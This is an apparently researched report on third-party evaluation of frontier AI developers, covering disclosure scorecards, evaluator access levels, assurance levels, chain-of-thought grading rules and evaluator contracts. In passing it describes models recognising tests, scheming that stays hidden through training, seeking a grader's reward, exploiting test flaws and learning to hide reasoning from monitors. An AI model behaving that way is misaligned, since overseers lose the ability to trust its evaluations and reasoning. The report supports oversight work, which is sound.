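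The reviewers who graded risk assessment read this material together with five other indicators, including tests for dangerous capabilities and rewards for people who report flaws. Each reviewer decided how to weight the six indicators and gave each company a single grade for all of them. A B means robust assessments with limited external review, and a C means partial assessments with little external input. OpenAI and Anthropic both averaged a C+. The Institute then averaged each company's grades for risk assessment and five other areas into an overall score. Outside testing had no grade of its own, so a reader can't tell how much it affected the result.

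The Institute therefore established only that OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.5 in this way. The Institute concedes that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also says that it is hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little.

Relying on public documents can put a candid company at a disadvantage. After OpenAI admitted that its outside tests finished late, the Institute recommended that it assess the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not disclose the timing of their tests, and neither received that recommendation. People who compile public documents professionally can also misread them. The Institute wrote that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, although the Institute's own grading sheet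 records that Meta's tests finished before broad internal use.

### Promises and whether companies kept them

A high score for a framework doesn't mean that the company has kept its promises. Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, although one of the Institute's reviewers thought that the company's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers credited the framework's detailed definitions and thresholds and its provisions for outside review, which a company can improve while promising less. According to the July report, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause.

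*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the December edition of the Institute's index. Despite that title, the index doesn't check promises one by one. A study of whether companies keep their commitments would list each promise with its deadline and the policy version it appeared in, then record whether the company kept it, missed it, changed it before it came due or left no evidence either way. Outsiders could fill in much of such a list for Anthropic's Risk Reports or the Seoul signatories' missing frameworks, but they would have less success with a promise to test a model thoroughly.

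Someone also has to keep doing this kind of tracking. Zach Stein-Perlman ran two public projects, AI Lab Watch and AISafetyClaims.org, that tracked what companies did and claimed about safety. When the Institute listed them in July 2026, he had not updated either since September 2025.

### Whether publishing more would be enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone isn't enough for people to know how far to trust frontier developers, because some information is confidential, interpreting disclosures takes expertise, and people are justifiably sceptical of companies "checking their own homework". The natural reply is that companies could publish far more than they do now.

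The reply about confidentiality is largely right. IBM scored 95 in the Transparency Index, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the Stanford list and stay in business. But IBM may have less to lose, since it is not among the companies that the Future of Life Institute chose for having the most capable models. A rival could learn something useful from the size and architecture of OpenAI's models. OpenAI and five other companies, including Google, scored zero for basic information of this kind.

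But a rival would gain nothing from knowing whether Anthropic's outside testers have financial ties to the company, or whether they finished testing before staff began using the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. Customers may have some influence too. On average, the four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosures about how they build their models.

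Some information is worth keeping secret even when a company has no commercial interest in it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 350 virology troubleshooting questions that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had kept private. If SecureBio published the questions, they could end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being any better at virology. There are good reasons to keep some information confidential, but companies withhold much more than those reasons justify.

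The need for experts to interpret published results is a weaker argument against relying on publication. Opus 4.7 succeeded on 96 per cent of its attempts at Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, which a lay reader might find alarming or impressive. Anthropic explains in the system card that the latest models come close to the maximum score on almost all puzzles of this type, so the score is no longer a good measure of how capable a model is. Companies can publish explanations like this, and where they don't, the organisations that produce scorecards can have experts interpret the results. Experts can't supply reasoning that a company has left out. Companies could publish that reasoning without giving outsiders access, but one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained in 2025 that the reasoning linking a test to the risk it was supposed to measure was "usually absent".

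The hardest problem is that the company chooses what to report. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. If a company runs ten tests and publishes only the eight with reassuring results, describing those eight in more detail would tell readers nothing about the other two.

A company could commit in advance to publishing the results of a fixed list of tests, whatever they showed. Readers would notice if a test was missing, as they can notice the missing uplift trials. But a fixed list wouldn't expose a test that the company ran badly, perhaps by giving the model too few attempts, or a checkpoint that misbehaved in a way nobody had thought to test for. Outside testers might know about these problems, but at OpenAI they need the company's permission to publish what they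 found before release. To find the rest, somebody has to look at records that the company didn't write for the public.

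## What evidence a check needs

Beyond published documents, a reviewer can ask for access to the model, including versions that customers never see, and for the company's internal records. Which of these a check needs depends on the claim. Anyone with an account can test whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, but they can't learn from the chatbot whether the company ran a refusal test before release or who read the results.

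### Evidence from the model

Outputs are the easiest evidence to get. If a model writes working code for breaking into a computer, the evaluator has proved that it can, but a failure may only mean that the evaluator did not draw the ability out. The result depends heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and chances to retry, and on how much computing the evaluator pays for. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the scores were a lower limit on what the models could do.

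Evaluators also need versions of the model with the safeguards switched off. If a filtered model gives no dangerous answers, it may lack the knowledge, or the filter may have blocked the answers. Testing the released version shows how well the safeguards hold, while testing without safeguards shows what an attacker would gain by getting past them.

Raw reasoning text can change how evaluators should interpret a clean result. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that high scores might block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52 per cent of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised a test, compared with none of the comparison samples. Evaluators who saw only the answers would have had no reason to treat the result with caution.

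Examining several checkpoints from a training run may reveal problems that are hidden in the final model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model escapes detection only if it judges well when to act on those goals and evaluators cannot understand its reasoning. The final model could meet both conditions even if an earlier checkpoint's scheming was detectable, because later training can hide a tendency. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and a model might hide it throughout. It still thinks the possibility of easier detection is enough reason to check.

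An evaluator who has the weights can record the activity inside the network while it answers, or train a copy further and watch how its behaviour changes. The evaluator can also use them to determine whether the model under test is the one being sold. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors without the weights could compare statistical signatures of the two models instead.

### Evidence from the company's records

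Training logs record what a company rewarded, which may differ from what it meant to reward. Anthropic has promised to check a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants its model to behave. The check is meant to find egregious inconsistencies that Claude itself can detect. Anthropic will describe the process in its Risk Reports, but an outsider would have to see the data Anthropic sampled from to check that the sample was representative.

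Logs can also show where a fault came from. A model may have learned to game its training because of one broken dataset, which the developer can remove, or because hundreds of training tasks each rewarded it slightly for doing so. Apollo Research worries that company teams will be under pressure to conclude that a fault is easy to diagnose and fix.

If a company runs ten tests and publishes eight, its test logs would show the other two, provided that it logged them. Computing records can reveal what the logs leave out. Suppose a company's chips ran for a total of 100 million hours in a quarter, but the training runs, tests and customer services it lists account for only 80 million. The auditor can then ask about the other 20 million. The company may have hidden a training run, or it may not know what its own teams were doing, which Brundage and colleagues would also count as a warning sign.

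Decision records show who approved a release, what they had read and how they responded to worrying results. Apollo Research wants developers to log every change they make during a training run and the observation that prompted it. Even if each change is sensible, a developer that keeps adjusting the training until the worrying signs disappear may have taught the model to hide them. Nobody yet knows how much of this adjustment is too much, and outsiders can't start to work it out until companies share the logs.

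Incident reports describe only what somebody noticed. Staff interviews can fill some of the gaps, since employees sometimes tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management. Employees also hold things back, and Homewood and colleagues list fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and doubt that speaking up would change anything as reasons. They note that a whole group may keep quiet when all its members gain from a release. They recommend private interviews that are credibly anonymous, which is harder to arrange if only three people worked on the system.

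### One fault at three depths

With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them, including the weights. The boundaries vary between authors. Brundage and colleagues, for example, call access black-box even when the evaluator can read the chain of thought and the scores the model uses to pick its next word.

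Suppose a model writes excellent code because it has learned to do whatever it predicts an automated grader would reward. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, this model looks just like one that is trying to help. A black-box evaluator could read thousands of its programs and find nothing wrong.

OpenAI and Apollo Research published a test for this fault in July 2026. The researchers trained models further on invented documents describing graders that reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python. The documents also said that another authority wanted ordinary for-loops. Depending on the version, that authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. A model can't use both forms for the same loop, so its choice shows whose wishes it follows. Apollo Research reports that the reinforcement learning used for production models makes them more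 inclined to seek reward. To run this test, an evaluator needs permission to train the model, but not necessarily a copy of its weights.

The test still covers only the choices somebody thought to set up. With white-box access, an evaluator could look for traces of the grader in the network's activity while the model works on ordinary tasks, then suppress them and see whether the code changes. That might expose a motive that appears in neither the outputs nor the reasoning text. These methods are immature, though, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that the activity in any one layer of a network does not represent all of a model's reasoning either.

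### Four levels of assurance

An evaluator who assesses a model accurately can still draw the wrong conclusions about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. The audited product may behave better than the company's other products, while staff use an internal version with wider permissions. The company may loosen a filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous when combined. The company may also protect its public service well but its model weights badly. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

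Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how many such errors an audit could have missed. The last column gives their January 2026 estimate of when each level would be feasible. For levels 3 and 4, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions, with filters on and off; reasoning text; a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous capabilities; some attempts to break safeguards; interviews with key staff | Already |
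| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of training and test logs; records of computing, decisions and incidents; staff from several teams | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive attacks; comparing policy with practice; matching the tested model to the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen; searching for undisclosed training | Possibly early 2027 |
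| 4: very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, including tamper-evident logs and physical sites | Unannounced inspections; tests of the hardware itself; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors at level 1 take most of what the company tells them at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a policy and the paperwork. They would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a procedure that exists only on paper. At level 2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, so they can catch negligence, cherry-picked results and a tested model that differs from the one on sale. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

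Level 3 would expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. It still wouldn't be enough in a very high-stakes situation if the company were expected to exploit any opening, because the company might have tampered with the monitoring or colluded with others. Only level 4 aims to rule out deliberate deception, even by a rich and determined company. Brundage and colleagues intend level 4 for uses such as a treaty between the United States and China, and they concede that it could still miss a completely new method of evasion.

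They estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and higher levels several million a year, though they call these figures very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

By December 2026, the forecast for level 2 looked about right on access and optimistic on everything else. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and had access to some technical staff, which is close to level 2 access, but they had three weeks and examined one system. METR started work at Anthropic only in October. Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI, announced in November,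 would run into 2027 and concern one kind of risk. None of these arrangements amounts to level 3, since METR's staff at Anthropic, for example, can't see the models' architecture.

### Designing a compliance review

A compliance review checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework, but the people designing one face many of the same choices about depth. Homewood and colleagues first consider who should do the review, and no kind of firm has all the skills needed. The four big accounting firms, which audited every company in the S&P 500 in 2017, are experienced at compliance work and at keeping secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research know a great deal about frontier AI but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025. One solution is to hire both kinds of firm, but it may then be unclear who is responsible for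 the result.

A reviewer can draw on four tiers of information. If a company's rule is that a named executive must approve each release, the organisation chart and board minutes show that the rule exists, and an approval email shows that the executive approved a particular release. An interview might reveal that she had ten minutes to read the test results, and the system logs might show that staff had already been using the model for a month when she approved it. A review that stopped at the email would pass the company. Each tier costs more to examine and exposes more confidential information than the one before it.

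Homewood and colleagues offer three ways to turn the findings into grades:

- The reviewer can grade each commitment as the company wrote it, for instance as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. This is cheap and easy to follow, but a vague commitment produces a grade that depends on who is reading it.
- The company or a contractor can translate each commitment into controls, which the reviewer marks as present or absent. To keep a safety case accurate after release, for example, a company might designate two people to monitor it and review the possible threats every quarter.
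- The reviewer can rate how mature each process is on a scale of one to five. In forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities, a company at level one does little or no forecasting. At level three, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results.

Checking controls makes the review more exact but leaves some of the judgement out of it. A company could have both monitors and every quarterly review in place and still have an inaccurate safety case. If the company chose the controls itself, the reviewer should say whether they were enough to meet the commitment.

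The board and senior managers would normally get the detailed report, and employees could read a lightly redacted version under a confidentiality agreement. The public might get anything from nothing to a detailed report with the company's planned corrections. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, keeps its review results confidential, although a power station may disclose that it was reviewed. Confidentiality can make staff more open with reviewers, but it gives outsiders no assurance.

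These choices lead to very different reviews. In the "minimalist" version Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads high-level documents, the company announces that a review took place, and no finding delays a release. In the "comprehensive" version, accountants and specialists use all four tiers every 12 months, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Both companies could truthfully say they had commissioned an independent review of their safety framework.

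### One claim, checked to the end

The claim to check is that graders cannot see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The Indian Express reported this as a rule in OpenAI's September guidelines. In reinforcement learning, these graders are often language models, and training strengthens whatever they score highly.

The rule protects the monitors that read this reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, showed that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model, o3-mini, cheating at programming tasks by reading its reasoning, and that this can work far better than watching only its actions and outputs. Adding the monitor to the reward even improved models when the training pressure was low. The fear is that under stronger pressure, models will learn to hide their plans. Training already discourages models from showing bad intentions in their answers,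 so ungraded reasoning is one of the few places where those intentions might still appear.

A reviewer would first make the rule precise enough that it could be shown to be false. One version is that no automated grader received any text from the chain of thought in any run that contributed to a named model. The evidence for it might be as follows, from weakest to strongest.

1. A manager signs a statement that the company follows the rule. The manager may be sincere and wrong. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts how a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward signal in the training of Claude Mythos. It also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.
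2. The finished model still reveals misconduct in its reasoning when evaluators test it. OpenAI has published part of its test suite for this, so outsiders can repeat some of the work. But the tests measure a possible effect of breaking the rule. When OpenAI's graders did see the chain of thought of some recent models, the scores on these tests stayed fairly constant.
3. Engineers who build the graders confirm the rule in interviews and describe any exceptions. They may know of exceptions that no document mentions, but they can't report a bug that nobody has found.
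4. The code that assembles each grader's input leaves the reasoning out. This shows what should happen from now on, in the code that the reviewer reads. An older version, or a grader that another team built, may work differently.
5. A sample of logged grader inputs contains no reasoning text. The affected grader handled 1.5 per cent of the training attempts for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. A random sample of 100 attempts would miss a fault of that size about one time in five.
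6. Software searches every logged input and finds none. OpenAI discovered its own mistake by building such a system and running it on past training. The search might overlook a paraphrase of the reasoning, and it can't cover a run that is missing from the logs.
7. Computing records show that the logs cover every run. At this point the claim could be false only if the search failed or somebody falsified the records, which auditors could not rule out below level 4.

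Most reviewers would have to stop before the end of this list. If they got as far as the full search, they could report that no grader input in the logs for the named model contained reasoning text, and that they had relied on OpenAI to provide complete logs. That finding would cover less than OpenAI's rule does, but it would be much stronger evidence than the manager's signature.

If the search finds reasoning text, the claim is false, and the reviewer has to ask how much harm the exposure did. In its review of OpenAI's case, Redwood Research described how the reassuring evidence could mislead. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in one in 1,000 of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 in every million attempts across the whole run. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) OpenAI's tests would have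 missed something so rare, but the training run was so large that these penalties might have been enough to teach the model to stop mentioning power.

The reviewer put the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3 per cent and said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of his added concern about deploying the models. But he concluded that the evidence would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting only what helped its case. Although OpenAI had answered his most important questions by adding information to its post, some of its reassurances still rested on evidence that it didn't share.

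Even if a developer is right that no grader saw a model's chain of thought, the chain of thought may not be trustworthy. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model for its answers can change how it reasons, and that a model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit its habits. Apollo Research adds that a developer might see alarming reasoning and respond by training the model on examples of nicer reasoning. If the developer does this often enough, the result is hard to distinguish from grading the chain of thought. To find out whether the rule against such grading achieves its purpose, a reviewer would therefore need the developer's decision records as well as the grader logs.

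### What a report must contain

Most people who rely on a check will never see the evidence, so evaluators have to explain in their report what they did with it. Under OpenAI's playbook, evaluators should name the claim and the exact system they tested, including its settings, tools and safeguards. They should also give the budget and explain how they tried to draw out the model's best performance. Without the budget, a reader can't tell whether a cyberattack failed after ten minutes or ten days of trying.

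Evaluators should also explain how they checked for misleading results. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about six hours. Evaluators can check, too, for tasks that appeared in the training data, tasks that nobody could solve, and refusals that were scored as failures. Treating refusals as inability understates what a model can do.

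Brundage and colleagues would add the scope, the assurance level, the reasoning behind each conclusion and the auditors' recommendations. They also want the report to list the assumptions behind its conclusions, so that readers can tell when those conclusions no longer hold. For example, a conclusion that depends on a particular filter no longer holds once the company replaces that filter, which could be a few days after publication. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), argues that developers, government agencies and independent researchers should follow common principles, despite their different interests.

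Readers also need to know what the evaluators did not see. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the summer pilot, while METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed. They did say that OpenAI had reported fixing all the flaws that affected its safeguards in use and that they had not verified the fixes, which keeps readers from mistaking the company's account for the evaluators' finding. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, rather than leave the gap unmentioned.

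### The case for secrecy and the replies

Companies have real reasons to refuse. Rivals can train their own models on another model's outputs, a technique known as distillation, and raw reasoning is especially useful for this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, treats distillation as both a safety and a commercial problem, and stresses protecting exact reasoning traces for cybersecurity. According to CNA, AI companies also worry that evaluators on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The Frontier Model Forum adds that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if the test requires infrastructure that the company can't securely share. Privacy law or export controls sometimes limit who may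 see the material.

Apollo Research's reply distinguishes two kinds of secret. Some information, such as training data and reasoning traces, is valuable only in bulk. Evaluators can analyse it on the developer's own machines, with strict limits on how much data can leave, so nobody could copy enough of it to be useful. Other secrets, such as an improvement to a training algorithm, fit in a few sentences. Technical barriers don't help once an evaluator has learned one of these, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

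Several methods reduce how much confidential information evaluators need to see. They can study an old training run, whose secrets are no longer as valuable, or only the data from the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. They can also write instructions for an automated search and let the developer run it and return the scores. This last method protects the data best, but the evaluators must trust the developer to run the search honestly, and they would probably need to see some raw data to get the instructions right.

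Other industries have physical and organisational ways to protect confidential information. Companies considering a merger, for example, let a "clean team" study confidential files in isolation from the people who could exploit them. Similarly, in the pilot at OpenAI, the company accompanied the researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the building. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip where evaluators can test a model without either side exposing its material to the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, though only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Enclaves also hide the tests from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them.

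These methods resolve most of the objection about bulk data, including the raw reasoning that OpenAI wants to protect. They work less well when the conclusion depends on a single fact. Redwood Research's reviewer wrote that the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post was the scale of its reinforcement learning, which the company keeps secret for commercial reasons. Without it, readers can't judge whether a grader's rare mistake was repeated often enough to change the model. An evaluator could learn the scale under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusion. The public would then rely on the evaluator's word instead of OpenAI's, which helps only if the evaluator is free to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

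## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator with good evidence and sound methods can still produce a report that outsiders should not rely on. Suppose somebody outside a developer could show that its new model hides mistakes from the people supervising it. The public might never hear about it because the developer invited somebody else, or because the evaluator depends on the developer's fees, has a contract that covers only cyberattacks, or needs permission to publish. The one engineer who knew where to look might also have kept quiet for fear of losing her job.

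Each of these failures corresponds to a question that a reader can ask about any evaluation:

1. Who selected the evaluator?
2. Who pays?
3. Who sets the scope, meaning the questions, models and records that the evaluator may examine?
4. Who controls publication?
5. What happens to staff who talk?

Evaluators are often independent in some respects but not others. Transluce, for example, takes no payment from OpenAI, but it cannot publish what it learns about some of the models it will test. An honest evaluator may write an accurate report even under a contract that compromises its independence, but readers can't distinguish that report from one by an evaluator who gave in to pressure.

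### The proposed minimum

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to frontier developers. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wanted every frontier developer to take in embedded evaluators, on at least these conditions:

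- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. No developer owns them, governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to ask for redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, customers' information, privacy and security.
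- The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings, for instance with a lawsuit, and the evaluators' funding is secure enough to survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the access that senior employees have when they do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The conditions leave gaps. They forbid payment that depends on the findings, but not payment by the developer. They call for independent evaluators but let developers choose them. They protect evaluators from retaliation but don't mention employees who talk to evaluators. That omission looked more serious two weeks later, when OpenAI dismissed three researchers.

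Some signatories, including the chief executive of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, would benefit from the conditions, though everybody signed in a personal capacity. But the conditions would also constrain these organisations, since an evaluator that accepted them could not sell consulting to the companies it examined.

The signatories wanted standards bodies or lawmakers to codify and enforce conditions like these. They cited AEF-1, the Forum's own standard for the conditions under which outside evaluators work, as an example. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters. Transluce will use AEF-1 in its report on OpenAI to document the terms it worked under. If other evaluators do the same, a deployer comparing two favourable reports could see that one team chose its own questions while the other worked through a list from the developer.

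### From a pledge to contracts

The signatories were responding to a promise in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 12 September. Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

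While negotiating the terms of outside review, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic became more open as the negotiations went on. On 14 October, METR published its own proposals, which included private staff interviews and timely publication. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

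Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require them to make redactions, but they may dispute these in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and access like that of an employee. METR is in the third tier. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an earlier stage, with less access and weaker publication rights.

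SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It has to submit its review to Anthropic for approval, and Anthropic will then consider promoting SecureBio to a tier with more access and wider publication rights.

METR's terms are much better. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks (the risks that a model will act against its developers' intentions). Anthropic withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work with other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers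 who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

Accenture, the consulting company, is a more awkward choice. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) put this contradiction in her headline, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. The arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

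Anthropic and Accenture already had other business together. In December 2025, they had announced a joint business group built around Claude, with training on the model for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it hardly needs Anthropic's evaluation fees. But it earns money by helping its clients use Claude, and a damning report about Claude would make that harder. The open letter, published the day Anthropic announced the evaluation partnership, includes a condition on commercial ties that would rule Accenture out.

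OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire on 16 November. It presented them as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz feared the company was retreating from it. The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. It leaves out who chose the evaluator because the developer did so every time.

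| Evaluator | Team and time | Who pays | Scope and access | Publication | Talking to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | METR | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
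| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | One chapter of one Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Unclear |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Team size unclear; investment over five years | Anthropic | Models, safeguards and alignment; less access than METR | Weaker rights than METR | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Unclear | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods | Two reports; OpenAI can redact evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Only staff on an approved list, unless OpenAI agrees |
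| Transluce at OpenAI | Team size unclear; six weeks from early December | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI's alignment tests; a handful of models | Editorial control, subject to redactions; nothing on internal-only models | No interviews in the published terms |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with METR setting priorities; a second study of monitoring | Unclear | Unclear |
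| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Unclear |

METR has better access at OpenAI than its row in the table suggests. OpenAI selected the training run, but METR can decide what to search for within it and which experiments to run. It can also sample checkpoints and the records of OpenAI's own monitoring. This access may matter more than a company laptop to anyone worried about faults that arise during training. OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of the second study in November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

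An evaluator loses its outside status if a developer buys it. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. If Goodfire had accepted, its researchers could have done the same work on the same models, but as OpenAI employees.

Developers have a fair reason to want a say in who gets access to their systems. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Attackers also target evaluators. Earlier in 2026, they stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But security screening doesn't require a developer to choose the organisation. A public body could choose the evaluator and let the developer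 vet the individuals.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, the officials whom regulators station inside large banks to spot dangerous risk-taking early, but accepts that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them. The number of evaluators also matters. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs predicted that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Krell was commenting as an outsider, and his company sells security services, but it's hard to see how six people could read everything a frontier developer writes about risk and also run their own tests.

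### What the contracts let evaluators tell the public

The contracts differ most in how they treat evidence. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Suppose Apollo Research concludes from three datasets that training rewarded a model for deceiving its supervisors. OpenAI could have the datasets redacted. Readers would still learn the conclusion, and Apollo Research could explain how the redaction limits readers' ability to assess it, but they would have to take it on trust.

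Letting a company redact evidence but not conclusions is still much better than the reverse, because few readers have the expertise to work out the conclusions from the evidence. This arrangement also improves on the summer pilot at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research couldn't disclose the redactions at all. CNA reports that they had expected greater transparency in later evaluations.

The permitted grounds for redaction matter as much as what happens after a redaction. Anthropic set narrow categories in advance for METR. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator could learn that an ordinary user couldn't. OpenAI may use the clause sparingly, and Transluce can disclose that restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But the open letter's list of grounds would give OpenAI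 much less room to request redactions.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models will probably harm the public more. Transluce will test at least one such model, but it can report publicly only on released ones. Suppose it finds that the released model misleads users in 1 per cent of tests and the internal model in 5 per cent. Its public report would contain only the first number. This is plausible, since OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra, which it scrapped, less honest with users than its released predecessor. An evaluator with the same contract could not have published that finding, even if it had made it first.

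OpenAI has some reason for the ban, since rivals could learn what is coming from a report on an unreleased model, and the model may change a great deal before release. Neither reason seems to justify a complete ban, because the evaluator could publish late or leave out details of the model's abilities. For now, the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent and can take complaints to it directly. But if the committee ignores a warning about an internal model, the public won't know about the warning.

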